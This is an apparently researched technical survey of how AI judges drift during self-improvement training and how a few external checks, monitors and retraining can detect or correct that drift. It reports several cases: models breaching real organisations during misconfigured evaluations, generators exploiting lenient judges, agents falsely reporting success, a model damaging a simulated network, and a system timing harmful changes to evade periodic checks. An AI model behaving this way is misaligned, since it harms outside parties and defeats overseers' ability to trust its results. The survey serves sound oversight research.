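
A measure from outside the model can still be wrong. Epoch AI, a research organisation, once estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified were flawed. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, before counting any flaws in the other 362. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

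METR found fewer wrongful rejections. The maintainers in its study reviewed failed patches for 27 problems and would have accepted a patch for only one of them. The two results measure different things, since a test can be too strict even if the patch it rejected was also wrong. Together with the maintainers' rejections of patches that passed, these results show that the tests pass some patches no maintainer would want and reject some good ones. Training on the test results would therefore reward some unwanted patches and penalise some good ones.

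Human verdicts are noisy. The maintainers rejected 32% of patches that their own projects had accepted, although on average they rated the human patches as about 90% of the way to being acceptable. Running only a few trials adds more noise. If a robot's true success rate is 60%, its score in 50 trials is typically off by about 7 points, enough to hide a modest improvement or suggest one that didn't happen. As with majority votes, random errors like these harm training less than consistent ones, such as a test that always rejects one kind of correct solution.

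Real-world results can arrive too late to describe the current system. If a system updates weekly and the outcome takes three months to arrive, the result describes a version about 13 updates old. The current version may have faults that the old one lacked. A developer can use a quicker measure, such as sign-ups instead of customers who stay for a year, but then has to check that the quick measure predicts the slow one.

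Narrow measures can also miss what people value. In τ-bench, a program compares the final database with the expected result. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that people playing the role of users judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The check was therefore almost useless for predicting users' verdicts. Those verdicts are an imperfect standard too, because the users had no real refund or flight at stake. Customers may also believe an agent's false report of success, so a developer needs both the database and the customer's opinion.

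Real trials can also harm people who never agreed to take part. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency.

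## Measuring drift with a small number of external checks

A developer can usually check only a small share of a generator's outputs against real-world results. A few hundred checks are often enough to reveal serious drift, as long as the developer picks the outputs at random and picks new ones as the generator changes.

### Drawing the sample

Suppose the model has written 8,000 maths solutions in the current round and the judge has graded them all. Checking for drift then takes four steps.

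1. Draw 128 of the solutions at random, whatever the judge decided about them.
2. Get a true verdict on each one from a reference answer, a test or a mathematician who hasn't seen the judge's verdict.
3. Subtract the share that are correct from the share the judge accepted. This estimates the judge-truth gap.
4. Repeat with new solutions in later rounds. If the gap has grown, the judge has drifted.

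Zhou audited many of the training runs this way, using the same 128 problems but new answers after each round. The answers have to be new because a judge's error rates depend on what the generator writes. In Zhou's main experiment, the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true accuracy was 51 points before training, and after training the judge accepted 94% of answers. Subtracting the old gap from the new acceptance rate would give an accuracy of 43%, more than twice the true figure.

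The problems may need replacing too. If the system writes its own practice problems, an old set can miss whole categories that the judge now grades badly.

### How many checks are enough

If a share a of the outputs are correct and the developer checks n of them, the estimate of a has a 95% margin of error of about

±1.96 · √(a(1 − a)/n)

At a true pass rate of 20%, 128 checks give a margin of error of 7 percentage points, and about 680 checks give 3 points. At a pass rate of 50%, where the margin is widest for a given number of checks, a 3-point margin takes about 1,070 checks. The number of checks needed is almost the same for 8,000 outputs as for 8 million. At the rates in Mercor's job listing, 680 verdicts from mathematicians would cost about $9,000 to $12,600 per round.

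The margin for the gap is about the same, because the developer can measure the judge's acceptance rate on thousands of outputs. Drift is harder to measure because it is the difference between two gaps, each with its own error. With 128 checks in each round, the margin for drift is about 10 points, which is small enough to detect the 23-point growth in Zhou's experiment but not growth of 5 points.

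A sample can also measure the generator's accuracy much more precisely than the judge's error rate. If the generator is right 90% of the time, 128 outputs include only about 13 wrong ones. If the judge accepts half of those, its true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 75%.

### Combining a few labels with many judge verdicts

The judge has already graded thousands of outputs, and a developer can use those verdicts to get more out of each true one. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate an average from many cheap predictions and correct it with a small number of true values, or labels. Here the predictions are the judge's verdicts:

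estimated accuracy = (judge's acceptance rate on N unlabelled outputs) − (average of judge's verdict minus true verdict on n labelled outputs)

Each verdict counts as 1 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect". Suppose the judge accepts 91.8% of 8,000 unlabelled solutions. In a separate set of 128 labelled solutions, 26 are correct but the judge accepts 118, so the correction is 92/128, or 71.9 points. Subtracting this from 91.8% gives an estimated accuracy of 19.9%.

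The variance of this estimate is

σ²(judge)/N + σ²(judge − truth)/n

The first term is small when N is large, so the second mostly determines how many labels the developer needs. The difference between the judge's verdict and the truth is +1 for a wrong output the judge accepts, −1 for a correct one it rejects, and 0 otherwise. With accuracy a, its variance is therefore

(1 − a) · false-positive rate + a · (1 − true-positive rate) − gap²

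At an accuracy of 20%, if a judge has a true-positive rate of 97% and a false-positive rate of 1.2%, the difference between its verdict and the true label has a variance of 0.0096 + 0.0060 − 0.0036², or about 0.016. Labels alone have a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so using this judge reduces the number of labels needed to about a tenth.

With rates of 96.5% and 90.6%, the variance is about 0.22, and using the judge is worse than ignoring it. This judge accepts almost everything, and its few rejections depend little on whether an answer is wrong, so they mostly add noise.

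Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by giving the judge a weight λ:

estimated accuracy = accuracy on labelled outputs + λ · (judge's acceptance rate on unlabelled outputs − its acceptance rate on labelled outputs)

At λ = 1 this is the original method, and at λ = 0 the estimate ignores the judge. The developer can estimate the best λ from the data. The table shows how many labels are needed for a margin of error of 3 points at 20% accuracy, assuming unlimited judge verdicts. The error rates are approximately those in Zhou's experiment.

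| Judge | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Labels needed at λ = 1 | Labels needed at the best λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 683 | 683 |
| Answers first, then compares | 97% | 1.2% | 67 | 65 |
| Ordinary judge before training | 96.4% | 65.1% | 1,128 | 631 |
| Ordinary judge after training | 96.5% | 90.6% | 924 | 678 |

At the best weight, the ordinary judge saves 8% of the labels before training and less than 1% afterwards. A judge therefore saves the fewest labels when it has drifted most, which is when the developer most needs to know about the drift. A developer who chooses the number of labels by assuming the judge is still good will have too few to measure the drift precisely.

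The saving with the good judge is also less reliable than it looks. This judge makes one error on average among 65 labelled outputs, and there is a 36% chance that it makes none. If it makes none, the estimated variance of the correction is zero and the calculated margin of error is far too small. Angelopoulos and colleagues also provide confidence intervals that don't rely on large-sample approximations, but these usually need more labels.

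The basic method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled outputs come from the same source. Labels from an earlier round break this assumption because a different version of the generator produced those outputs.

Another approach is to measure the judge's two error rates and work backwards from its acceptance rate:

accuracy = (acceptance rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

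*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the two rates in a more elaborate estimate, which can also allow for a judge that is better on some kinds of output than others. The simple formula shows why the rates must be current. After training, the ordinary judge in the table accepts 91.8% of outputs, and with its old error rates the formula gives an accuracy of 85% instead of 20%. Even with current rates, the formula gives 32% if the false-positive rate is one percentage point too low and 4% if it is one point too high.

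### A limit on how many labels a judge can save

No correction method can make a poor judge save many labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that a judge can reduce the number of labels by at most a factor of

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. The result covers every unbiased method that labels outputs at random and knows nothing about the judge beyond its yes-or-no verdicts.

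Their best-known result applies when the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the generator is. In that case, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at best halve the number of labels needed. For example, the limit applies to a generator that is right 90% of the time and a judge that is right 85% of the time.

Neither judge in the worked example meets the theorem's condition. The generator is right 20% of the time, while the good judge's verdicts are right 98% of the time, so that judge's tenfold saving in labels doesn't contradict the theorem. The drifted judge's verdicts are right 27% of the time, below the required half. A second theorem has no such condition, so it applies to both judges. Under this theorem, ρ² cannot exceed the difference between a judge's true-positive and false-positive rates. The difference is 0.059 for the drifted judge, so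 that judge can save at most 6% of the labels.

The factor-of-two limit starts to matter when a generator improves and its judge doesn't. Early on, the judge may be right much more often than the generator and save many labels, but the saving shrinks as the generator catches up. The limit is higher for a judge that stays more accurate than the generator. For example, it is a factor of four if the generator is right at least half the time and the judge makes half as many errors.

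In experiments with 2024 models, the possible savings were usually smaller than the limit. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, savings exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Savings rose somewhat when the judge gave a probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict, but they stayed below a factor of two when it judged a stronger model.

Dorner and colleagues also warn against relying on how often a judge agrees with the truth. In the example, a judge that accepts 20% of answers at random would agree with the truth 68% of the time and have a gap of zero, but it would save no labels.

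A judge with high agreement can also rank versions of a generator in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a developer uses its answers as the answer key. Version A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and version B gets those 80 plus 10 more. Because each question has only two possible answers, a version that is wrong on the same question as the judge matches the key. Version A therefore scores 95 against the key and version B scores 90, although B answers 5 more questions correctly.

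### Why a check set wears out

Using true answers to choose between versions creates a different problem. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions on the same 128 problems, and all of them have a true accuracy of 20%. If their errors are unrelated, the highest score will be about 27% on average. That score overstates the winner's accuracy because the developer picked the winner for its score on those problems.

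If the developer fixes all 20 versions in advance, standard statistical corrections can allow for this. But in a self-improvement loop, each new version depends on the scores of earlier ones. Some changes survive because they happen to suit the 128 problems, even if the generator never sees those problems. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) showed that a developer can slow this process by revealing less about each result.

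One of their arguments relies on counting the possible sequences of test results. If the check set returns only "pass" or "fail", 20 tests have 2²⁰ possible sequences, or about a million. Each sequence leads to one final version, so the chance that the check set misleads the developer about the final version is at most about a million times the chance for one version chosen in advance.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a cautious bound that holds at any pass rate. By that bound, about 740 checks are enough to estimate a single version's pass rate to within 5 points at 95% confidence. The table shows how many more are needed if the same set is used for 20 decisions.

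| What each of the 20 tests reveals | Checks needed |
| --- | --- |
| Pass or fail, and the developer retires the set after the second failure | 1,800 |
| Pass or fail | 3,500 |
| Score to the nearest percentage point | 19,000 |

These guarantees cover the worst case, and a set will often last longer. They still give a reason to hide detailed scores from the system, and hiding them seemed to do little harm to Park and Choi's website agent.

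Dwork and colleagues' main algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a version's score on the training data with its score on the check set. If the two are close, it reports only that they are close. If they differ, it returns a score with random noise added. The number of tests it can handle grows exponentially with the size of the check set, as long as the number of tests that reveal overfitting grows no faster than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes a similar method, identifies this condition as Thresholdout's main limit.

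The Ladder, which Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed in 2015 for machine-learning competitions, reveals a new score only when an entry clearly beats the previous best. A simpler precaution is to use one set of problems for choosing versions and another only for measuring drift. The second set still becomes less reliable if the developer changes the training in response to its results.

### Monitors that use no true verdicts

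A developer can also watch for drift without labels by measuring how far a system's outputs have moved from where they started. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, do this with a Goal Drift Index, a weighted sum of four differences between the current outputs and the original model's:

- meaning (weight 0.38), from the distance between numerical representations of the texts
- overall distribution (0.29), from how a collection of these representations has shifted
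- structure (0.21), such as length, number of lines and use of lists
- vocabulary (0.12), from how often each word or word fragment appears.

They chose the weights and the alarm threshold, 0.44, using human judgments of drift on 18 tasks, so the monitor needed some outside information at the start. They then had Qwen3-8B revise its work for up to 20 cycles on 189 tasks in programming, maths and truthful question answering. The index averaged between 0.32 and 0.35 in each area. Quality rose by 18% on programming, 17% on maths and 4% on truthfulness.

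The index can detect a sudden change in the kind of output, such as when a model starts answering every question with 1, but not whether the change is good or bad. A correct new method may look like drift, and one wrong digit can make a solution wrong without noticeably affecting any of the four measures. Even a complete change in structure and vocabulary would add only 0.33 to the index, too little to trigger the alarm by itself.

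The index also compares the generator with its own past rather than the judge with the truth. At the start of Zhou's experiment it would have been zero, although the judge was already far too lenient. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor can miss faults the original model already had. They also checked separately against explicit rules and found 170 violations on the truthfulness tasks, more than half of them fabrications, while the average index on those tasks stayed below the threshold.

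Sahoo and colleagues expect that an unmonitored system would have drifted more, but they did not run one for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show that monitoring prevented drift. They measured quality against reference solutions and used the results to write the instructions for the next cycle, so the improvement didn't come from a closed loop. The paper gives two figures for the share of tasks that converged, 27.5% and 91.5%.

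Other signals that need no labels, such as a rising acceptance rate or growing agreement among judges, are just as ambiguous. A developer can use them to decide when to get true verdicts on a new random sample, but only those verdicts can show whether the judge is still right.

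## Whether external checks correct drift

Comparing a judge's verdicts with the correct ones on a sample of outputs can show that the judge has drifted. Whether the drift goes away depends on what the developer does next, and there are four main options.

- **Stop the run** and go back to the version with the best true score. This keeps earlier gains but teaches the generator nothing new.
- **Block a change** that doesn't raise the true score. This keeps new faults out but leaves existing ones in place.
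- **Retrain the judge** on the true verdicts. This improves the feedback in later rounds but doesn't undo what the generator learned from the old feedback.
- **Train the generator** on the true results. This can correct the generator itself, at least on problems like the ones checked.

### Stopping a run and blocking changes

About 174 true answers were enough for Shafayat and colleagues to tell when to stop majority-vote training.

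An automated system can act on the same kind of warning. Chen and colleagues describe A-Evolve-Training, which ran the later training of a 30-billion-parameter model for four rounds over several weeks without human involvement. Partway through, it detected that its changes were raising its own development score to record highs without improving its results on an external target. It could detect this because it had an external score to compare with its own. From then on, it counted a high development score as evidence against a change. The final model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, where the best human entry scored 0.87. There was only one run and no comparison, so nobody knows how much the correction contributed.

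Blocking worked well for Park and Choi's website agent, whose conversions never fell when a gate accepted only measured improvements. But *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every change that improves an agent and reject every change that doesn't. The proof treats agents as programs that propose changes to themselves, and allows a proposal to take the gate into account. The result holds even if the gate makes some random choices or the agent cannot see the gate.

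Developers can regain guarantees by limiting the problem, for example with time limits, a fixed number of candidates or a restricted set of edits. The conversion gate avoided the difficulty because it guaranteed only that a change had raised conversions in one simulation, not that the agent had become better in general.

### Retraining the judge

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the generator trains against a reward model built from people's choices between answers. The reward model becomes less reliable as the generator's answers change. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic dealt with this by collecting new human comparisons and retraining roughly once a week. Developers now call this iterated RLHF.

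*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested how well iterated RLHF works. The test ran in three-step rounds, with a 7-billion-parameter "gold" model in place of people.

1. The generator, which had 410 million parameters, wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model marked the better answer in each pair.
2. A new judge with 70 million parameters trained on these comparisons.
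3. The generator trained against the new judge.

The experiment had four rounds, and most versions of it were repeated eight times. In the first round, the gold score collapsed and became negative once the generator's KL divergence from its starting point reached about 200. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at such distances, and the judge's scores were closer to the gold model's. Most versions improved little after three rounds, and all still showed some overoptimisation.

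More data explains part of the improvement. In the best version, each new judge trained on every comparison collected so far, so the first judge had 1,000 comparisons and the fourth had 4,000. But judges trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also prevented the collapse, so fresh comparisons helped even when the amount of data stayed the same.

A better judge did not reliably repair a generator that was already overoptimised. The best results came from restarting the generator from its original weights each round and training it against the new judge. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued training the overoptimised generator, its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. They attribute this to a loss of variety in its answers, which leaves later training little to select from. Starting the generator partway between its earlier and later weights improved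 the average, but the worst runs did not recover.

These models are tiny by current standards, and the gold model's verdicts are more consistent than people's would be. Even so, a developer who retrains the judge should also keep an early copy of the generator to restart from.

### How quickly judges go out of date

A judge can become less accurate even if nobody trains a generator against it, because newer models write different answers. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this using a weaker group of models released between June and October 2024 and a stronger group released between September 2024 and March 2025. For each maths problem, a judge read a correct and an incorrect answer by the same model and had to pick the correct one.

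Across three judge models and three training methods, judges trained on the weaker models' answers were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on the stronger models' answers. Training the judges on the stronger models' answers instead raised their accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

The fall in accuracy doesn't by itself show that the judges were out of date, since a stronger model's mistakes may be harder for any judge to spot. The gain from new training data helps to separate the two explanations. A Llama judge trained with DPO lost 5.5 points on the stronger models' answers and gained 7.0 from new data. When trained only to imitate good verdicts, the same judge lost 4.1 points and gained just 0.3 from new data.

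Developers don't always have to train a new judge from scratch. For two of the three judge models, training the old judge further worked about as well. Judges trained on the stronger models' answers also stayed within about 3 points of the old judges, or did better, on the weaker models' answers.

In many cases, judges lost more accuracy on questions absent from their training than on new answers to familiar questions, with a difference of up to 10 points. If a self-improving system writes its own problems, its judge may need training on the new problems as well as the new answers. None of the generators here had trained against the judges, so a judge inside a self-improvement loop may go out of date faster than these did.

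### Training on a few true answers

A developer with few true answers can train on those and use majority votes for the remaining questions. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested such mixtures on Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *TraPO*. Their method, also called TraPO, selects which votes to train on. The table shows average scores on six maths tests and on three tests of other subjects.

| Training questions | Maths | Other subjects |
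| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| 45,000 with votes | 38.2 | 52.4 |
| 1,000 with true answers | 39.4 | 52.1 |
| 1,000 with true answers, 3,000 with votes | 39.2 | 50.2 |
| 1,000 with true answers, 3,000 with votes selected by TraPO | 42.6 | 56.1 |
| 4,000 with true answers | 43.1 | 56.7 |
| 4,000 with true answers, 12,000 with votes selected by TraPO | 45.6 | 59.7 |
| 45,000 with true answers | 45.5 | 57.3 |

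Training on 1,000 questions with true answers improved maths results slightly more than training on 45,000 questions with votes. Adding votes on another 3,000 questions to the true answers did not help, and rewards for confidence raised the maths average to at most 40.0. True answers on some questions therefore did little to correct bad feedback on others. The model improved much more when the true answers were also used to help decide which votes to trust.

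TraPO chooses which questions without true answers to train on by tracking how the model's answers change during training. For questions with true answers, it records the share of attempts that are correct after each pass through the data. For the others, it records the share that agree with the majority answer. It then selects those whose records look most like the records of the questions with true answers.

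TraPO compares records by their cosine similarity. If the share of correct attempts rises from 20% to 40% to 60%, a question on which agreement rises from 10% to 20% to 30% has a similarity of 1. Steady agreement of 90% scores 0.93, and agreement that falls from 60% to 40% to 20% scores 0.71. A wrong majority answer can also gain support steadily, so TraPO estimates which votes are reliable but doesn't verify them. The estimates were useful on average, since the model did much better on the most similar tenth of the questions than on the least similar tenth.

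In both mixtures, a quarter of the questions had true answers. The larger mixture used 4,000 true answers, 9% of the full 45,000, and the model trained on it matched the maths average of the model trained on the full set. According to the paper's abstract, the mixture-trained model won on all benchmarks, but in the detailed results it was behind on two maths tests and level on a third.

The clearest evidence about drift comes from training Llama-3.1-8B. Training without true answers collapsed within tens of steps, but with TraPO the model kept improving, much as it did when trained on true answers.

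Giving the model true answers in one subject did not improve its results in others where it still learned from ordinary voting. The model trained on votes for 1,000 maths questions and 1,000 questions from other subjects averaged 48.9 on the other subjects. Replacing the maths votes with true answers lowered this average to 45.8. With the same true answers, TraPO reached 56.9.

Which cases a developer checks can matter too. Zenil and colleagues gave a system the artificial task of discovering a hidden rule. Without outside checks, its true accuracy stayed nearly flat, although its conclusions were perfectly consistent with the evidence it had accepted. With checks on randomly chosen cases, accuracy rose to 99.0%, about 45 points higher than without checks, and the system found the exact rule in 87.5% of trials. It found the rule sooner when it chose the most informative cases itself, but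 random cases are still better for measuring drift.

### Checking the steps as well as the answer

A solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. For example, a model might write that 9 × 5 = 50 and still give the correct final answer of 45. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (Zhang, 2026) describes a method, Verified Self-Improvement, meant to remove such solutions from training.

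A program compares the final answer with the answer key and recalculates the arithmetic it can find. It also looks for quantities that change without explanation and for impossible values, such as a negative number of people. In the first round, it rejected 34% of the solutions whose final answers were correct.

Zhang trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for five rounds on its own solutions to GSM8K problems and compared several rules for choosing which solutions to train on. Before this training, the model scored 80.5% on GSM8K and 45.5% on MATH-500.

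| Solutions kept for training | Number kept in round 1 | GSM8K after round 5 | MATH-500 after round 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One per problem, at random | 7,473 | 73.2% | 41.4% |
| Those with the majority answer | 47,561 | 85.1% | 48.0% |
| Those with the correct answer | 46,836 | 85.8% | 46.2% |
| Those that also passed the step checks | 30,983 | 91.0% | 51.2% |

Without a filter, the model performed worse by the third round than it had at the start. Filtering by majority vote prevented this decline almost as well as filtering with the answer key, so preventing it didn't require an external check. The model's majority answers were a good substitute for the key because it already got most problems right.

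The step checks produced the largest improvement, but other differences may explain part of it. The unfiltered model had about a sixth as much training data as the models filtered by answer. Zhang also cut off answers at 2,048 tokens during testing, so some of the improvement may come from learning to finish sooner. The program probably also rejects some sound solutions, because it tracks quantities with simple text matching, and a quantity such as the number of apples can change for valid reasons.

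### Selection by the environment

A developer can also choose training data by the consequences of a model's actions. In *Survival is the Only Reward*, Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model access to a simulated network of Linux computers and told it to free up storage space. The model explored the network, wrote code and ran it. Only attempts that produced a net gain in free space entered the training data for the next version.

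In separate test runs, the second version freed about 3.5 times as much space as the first, and the thirteenth about 5.4 times as much. The average hardly changed between the third and ninth versions.

The researchers trained three series of models that kept different amounts and kinds of past data. All three relied on the environment to select attempts. The experiment shows that a model can improve through this kind of selection, but not that the selection prevented drift, because there was no comparison series that used an internal judge.

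Free space is a stand-in for whatever a computer's owner wants, although Dodgson and colleagues claim that their design makes it impossible to optimise a stand-in measure. Some runs ended because the model had damaged the simulated network so badly that nobody could use it, and free space doesn't fully measure that damage.

### A customer-service system with several checks

The most complete example from real use is a customer-service agent for food delivery that Meituan operates in seven regions. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company replaced OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with its own 31-billion-parameter model. Each update has four stages.

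1. An outside AI model looks for failures in live conversations, and independent reviews confirm them.
2. The outside model works out whether the agent or something else, such as a faulty tool, caused each failure. If the agent was at fault, the outside model prepares a correction for its first wrong decision.
3. The agent makes its own decision at that point and trains to match a copy of itself that has seen the diagnosis and the correction.
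4. The new version must score at least as well as the current one in simulation and inspection. It then needs a successful live comparison with GPT-5.4 and a person's approval.

The simulator checks whether an action such as a refund took place, so the agent can't pass just by saying that it did.

Over five updates, the share of the agent's conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4. This measure comes from the same kind of inspection that supplies the training examples, so the agent may partly have learned what the inspectors accept. The agent's success rate in simulation also rose, from 93.0% to 94.1%, though GPT-5.4 remained ahead. Customer satisfaction went from 4.6 points below GPT-5.4's to 1.7 points above it.

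These comparisons show that the agent improved, but they don't isolate the effect of the checks, because they were with GPT-5.4 and not with an unchecked version of the same loop. Jiang and colleagues did compare ways of learning from the corrections. Ordinary training on the corrected examples collapsed. After preference training, the agent handed customers to a human immediately and passed only 15.1% of simulated cases. Even accurate corrections can damage a generator if the training method is unsuitable, which is a good reason to test every new version before release.

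### A simple model of periodic checks

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the gap between the judge's scores and real-world results grows by 2 points per round. Suppose also that every five rounds the developer runs a check and retrains, which removes 80% of the gap.

Starting from zero, the gap reaches 10 points before the first check and falls to 2 after it. It then rises to 12 and falls to 2.4. Eventually it settles into a cycle between 12.5 points just before a check and 2.5 just after, because removing 80% of 12.5 cancels the 10 points of growth. If growth is g points per round, checks come every k rounds, and each check removes a share r, the cycle settles at

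gap before a check = kg / r

gap after a check = (1 − r)kg / r

A developer who wants the gap to stay below some limit can rearrange the first formula. For a limit of 5 points with the same growth and repair rates, checks must come every 5 × 0.8 / 2 = 2 rounds.

The calculation fails in three common situations.

Suppose drift accelerates, with the gap growing by a fixed percentage each round instead of a fixed number of points. A check every five rounds that removes 80% of the gap prevents long-term growth only if the gap grows by less than 38% per round, since the check leaves one fifth of the gap and 1.38⁵ is about 5. With a check every ten rounds, the limit is about 17%. Above these rates, the gap keeps growing until it reaches its maximum of 1 − accuracy.

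Suppose a biased test makes the gap look 5 points smaller than it is, and each check removes 80% of the gap the developer can measure. The true gap then settles into a cycle, falling to 7.5 points after each check and growing to 17.5 before the next. More frequent checks narrow this cycle but do not remove the 5-point bias.

**Some damage is permanent.** If checks can't repair 0.2 of the 2 points that each round adds to the gap, the permanent part of the gap grows by one point every five rounds, no matter how often the developer checks. The gap also doesn't measure all of the harm, since Wolf and colleagues' overoptimised generators kept writing poor answers even after the judges had improved.

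### How often to check

The formula suggests there may be no universal minimum rate of outside feedback, because the rate needed depends on how fast the system drifts. Even with the same model and task, only three of Zhou's five Gemma runs drifted.

To isolate the effect of frequency, an experiment would hold the total number of true verdicts constant. In the illustration, suppose the developer gets 200 true verdicts every round instead of 1,000 every five rounds. If five small checks in a row, with no growth between them, removed the same 80% of the gap as one large check, each would remove about 28%. The gap would eventually vary between about 5.3 and 7.3 points instead of between 2.5 and 12.5. Its peak would be much lower, but its average would fall only from about 7.5 to 6.3. Small checks may be too noisy to work this well.

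The closest real comparison comes from RLHF. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes three ways to use the same total number of comparison batches:

- collect them all on the original generator's answers
- train a new generator and reward model after every 400 batches, and collect the next batches on the new generator's answers
- update both models continually as comparisons arrive.

According to the paper, periodic updating works better than collecting all the comparisons at the start, and the advantage grows as the period gets shorter. This supports spreading checks over a run. But continual updating also adjusts the existing models instead of starting new ones, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of frequency. It also concerns how much performance improves with a given number of comparisons, not the smallest number that would keep drift under control.

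The minimum amount of outside signal, which Chen and colleagues list as an open problem, therefore remains unknown. A system might also adapt to the timing of its checks, for example by making changes whose harm appears only after the next check. *The Self-Improvement Problem* leaves the rate of drift in this situation to future work. Developers could make such adaptation harder by checking at random times.

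The table brings together the main evidence for each use of external checks.

| Intervention | Setting | Comparison | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop at the peak | Majority-vote training on hard maths | Continuing the run | Kept nearly all the gains; continuing led to collapse |
| Block changes that don't raise the measured result | Website agent with simulated visitors | Gates using the agent's claim or a stronger model | 113.0 final conversions, against 76.7 and 86.7 |
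| Retrain the judge and restart the generator | RLHF with simulated human preferences | First round only | Prevented the collapse; little further gain after three rounds |
| Retrain the judge but keep the generator | The same | Restarting the generator | Did not recover from overoptimisation |
| Train the judge on newer models' answers | Choosing the correct maths answer | Judge trained on older models' answers | 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate |
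| Add selected votes to 1,000 true answers | Maths training | True answers alone | 42.6, against 39.4 |
| Keep only solutions with correct answers | Five rounds of school maths | No filter; majority vote | 85.8%, against 73.2% and 85.1% |
| Check the steps as well | The same | Correct answers only | 91.0%, against 85.8% |
| Train on actions that freed storage | Simulated computer network | No internal-judge comparison | About 5.4 times as much space freed by version 13 |
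| Correct failures and test each new version | Live customer service | GPT-5.4, but no unchecked loop | Failures fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, against 4.60% for GPT-5.4 |
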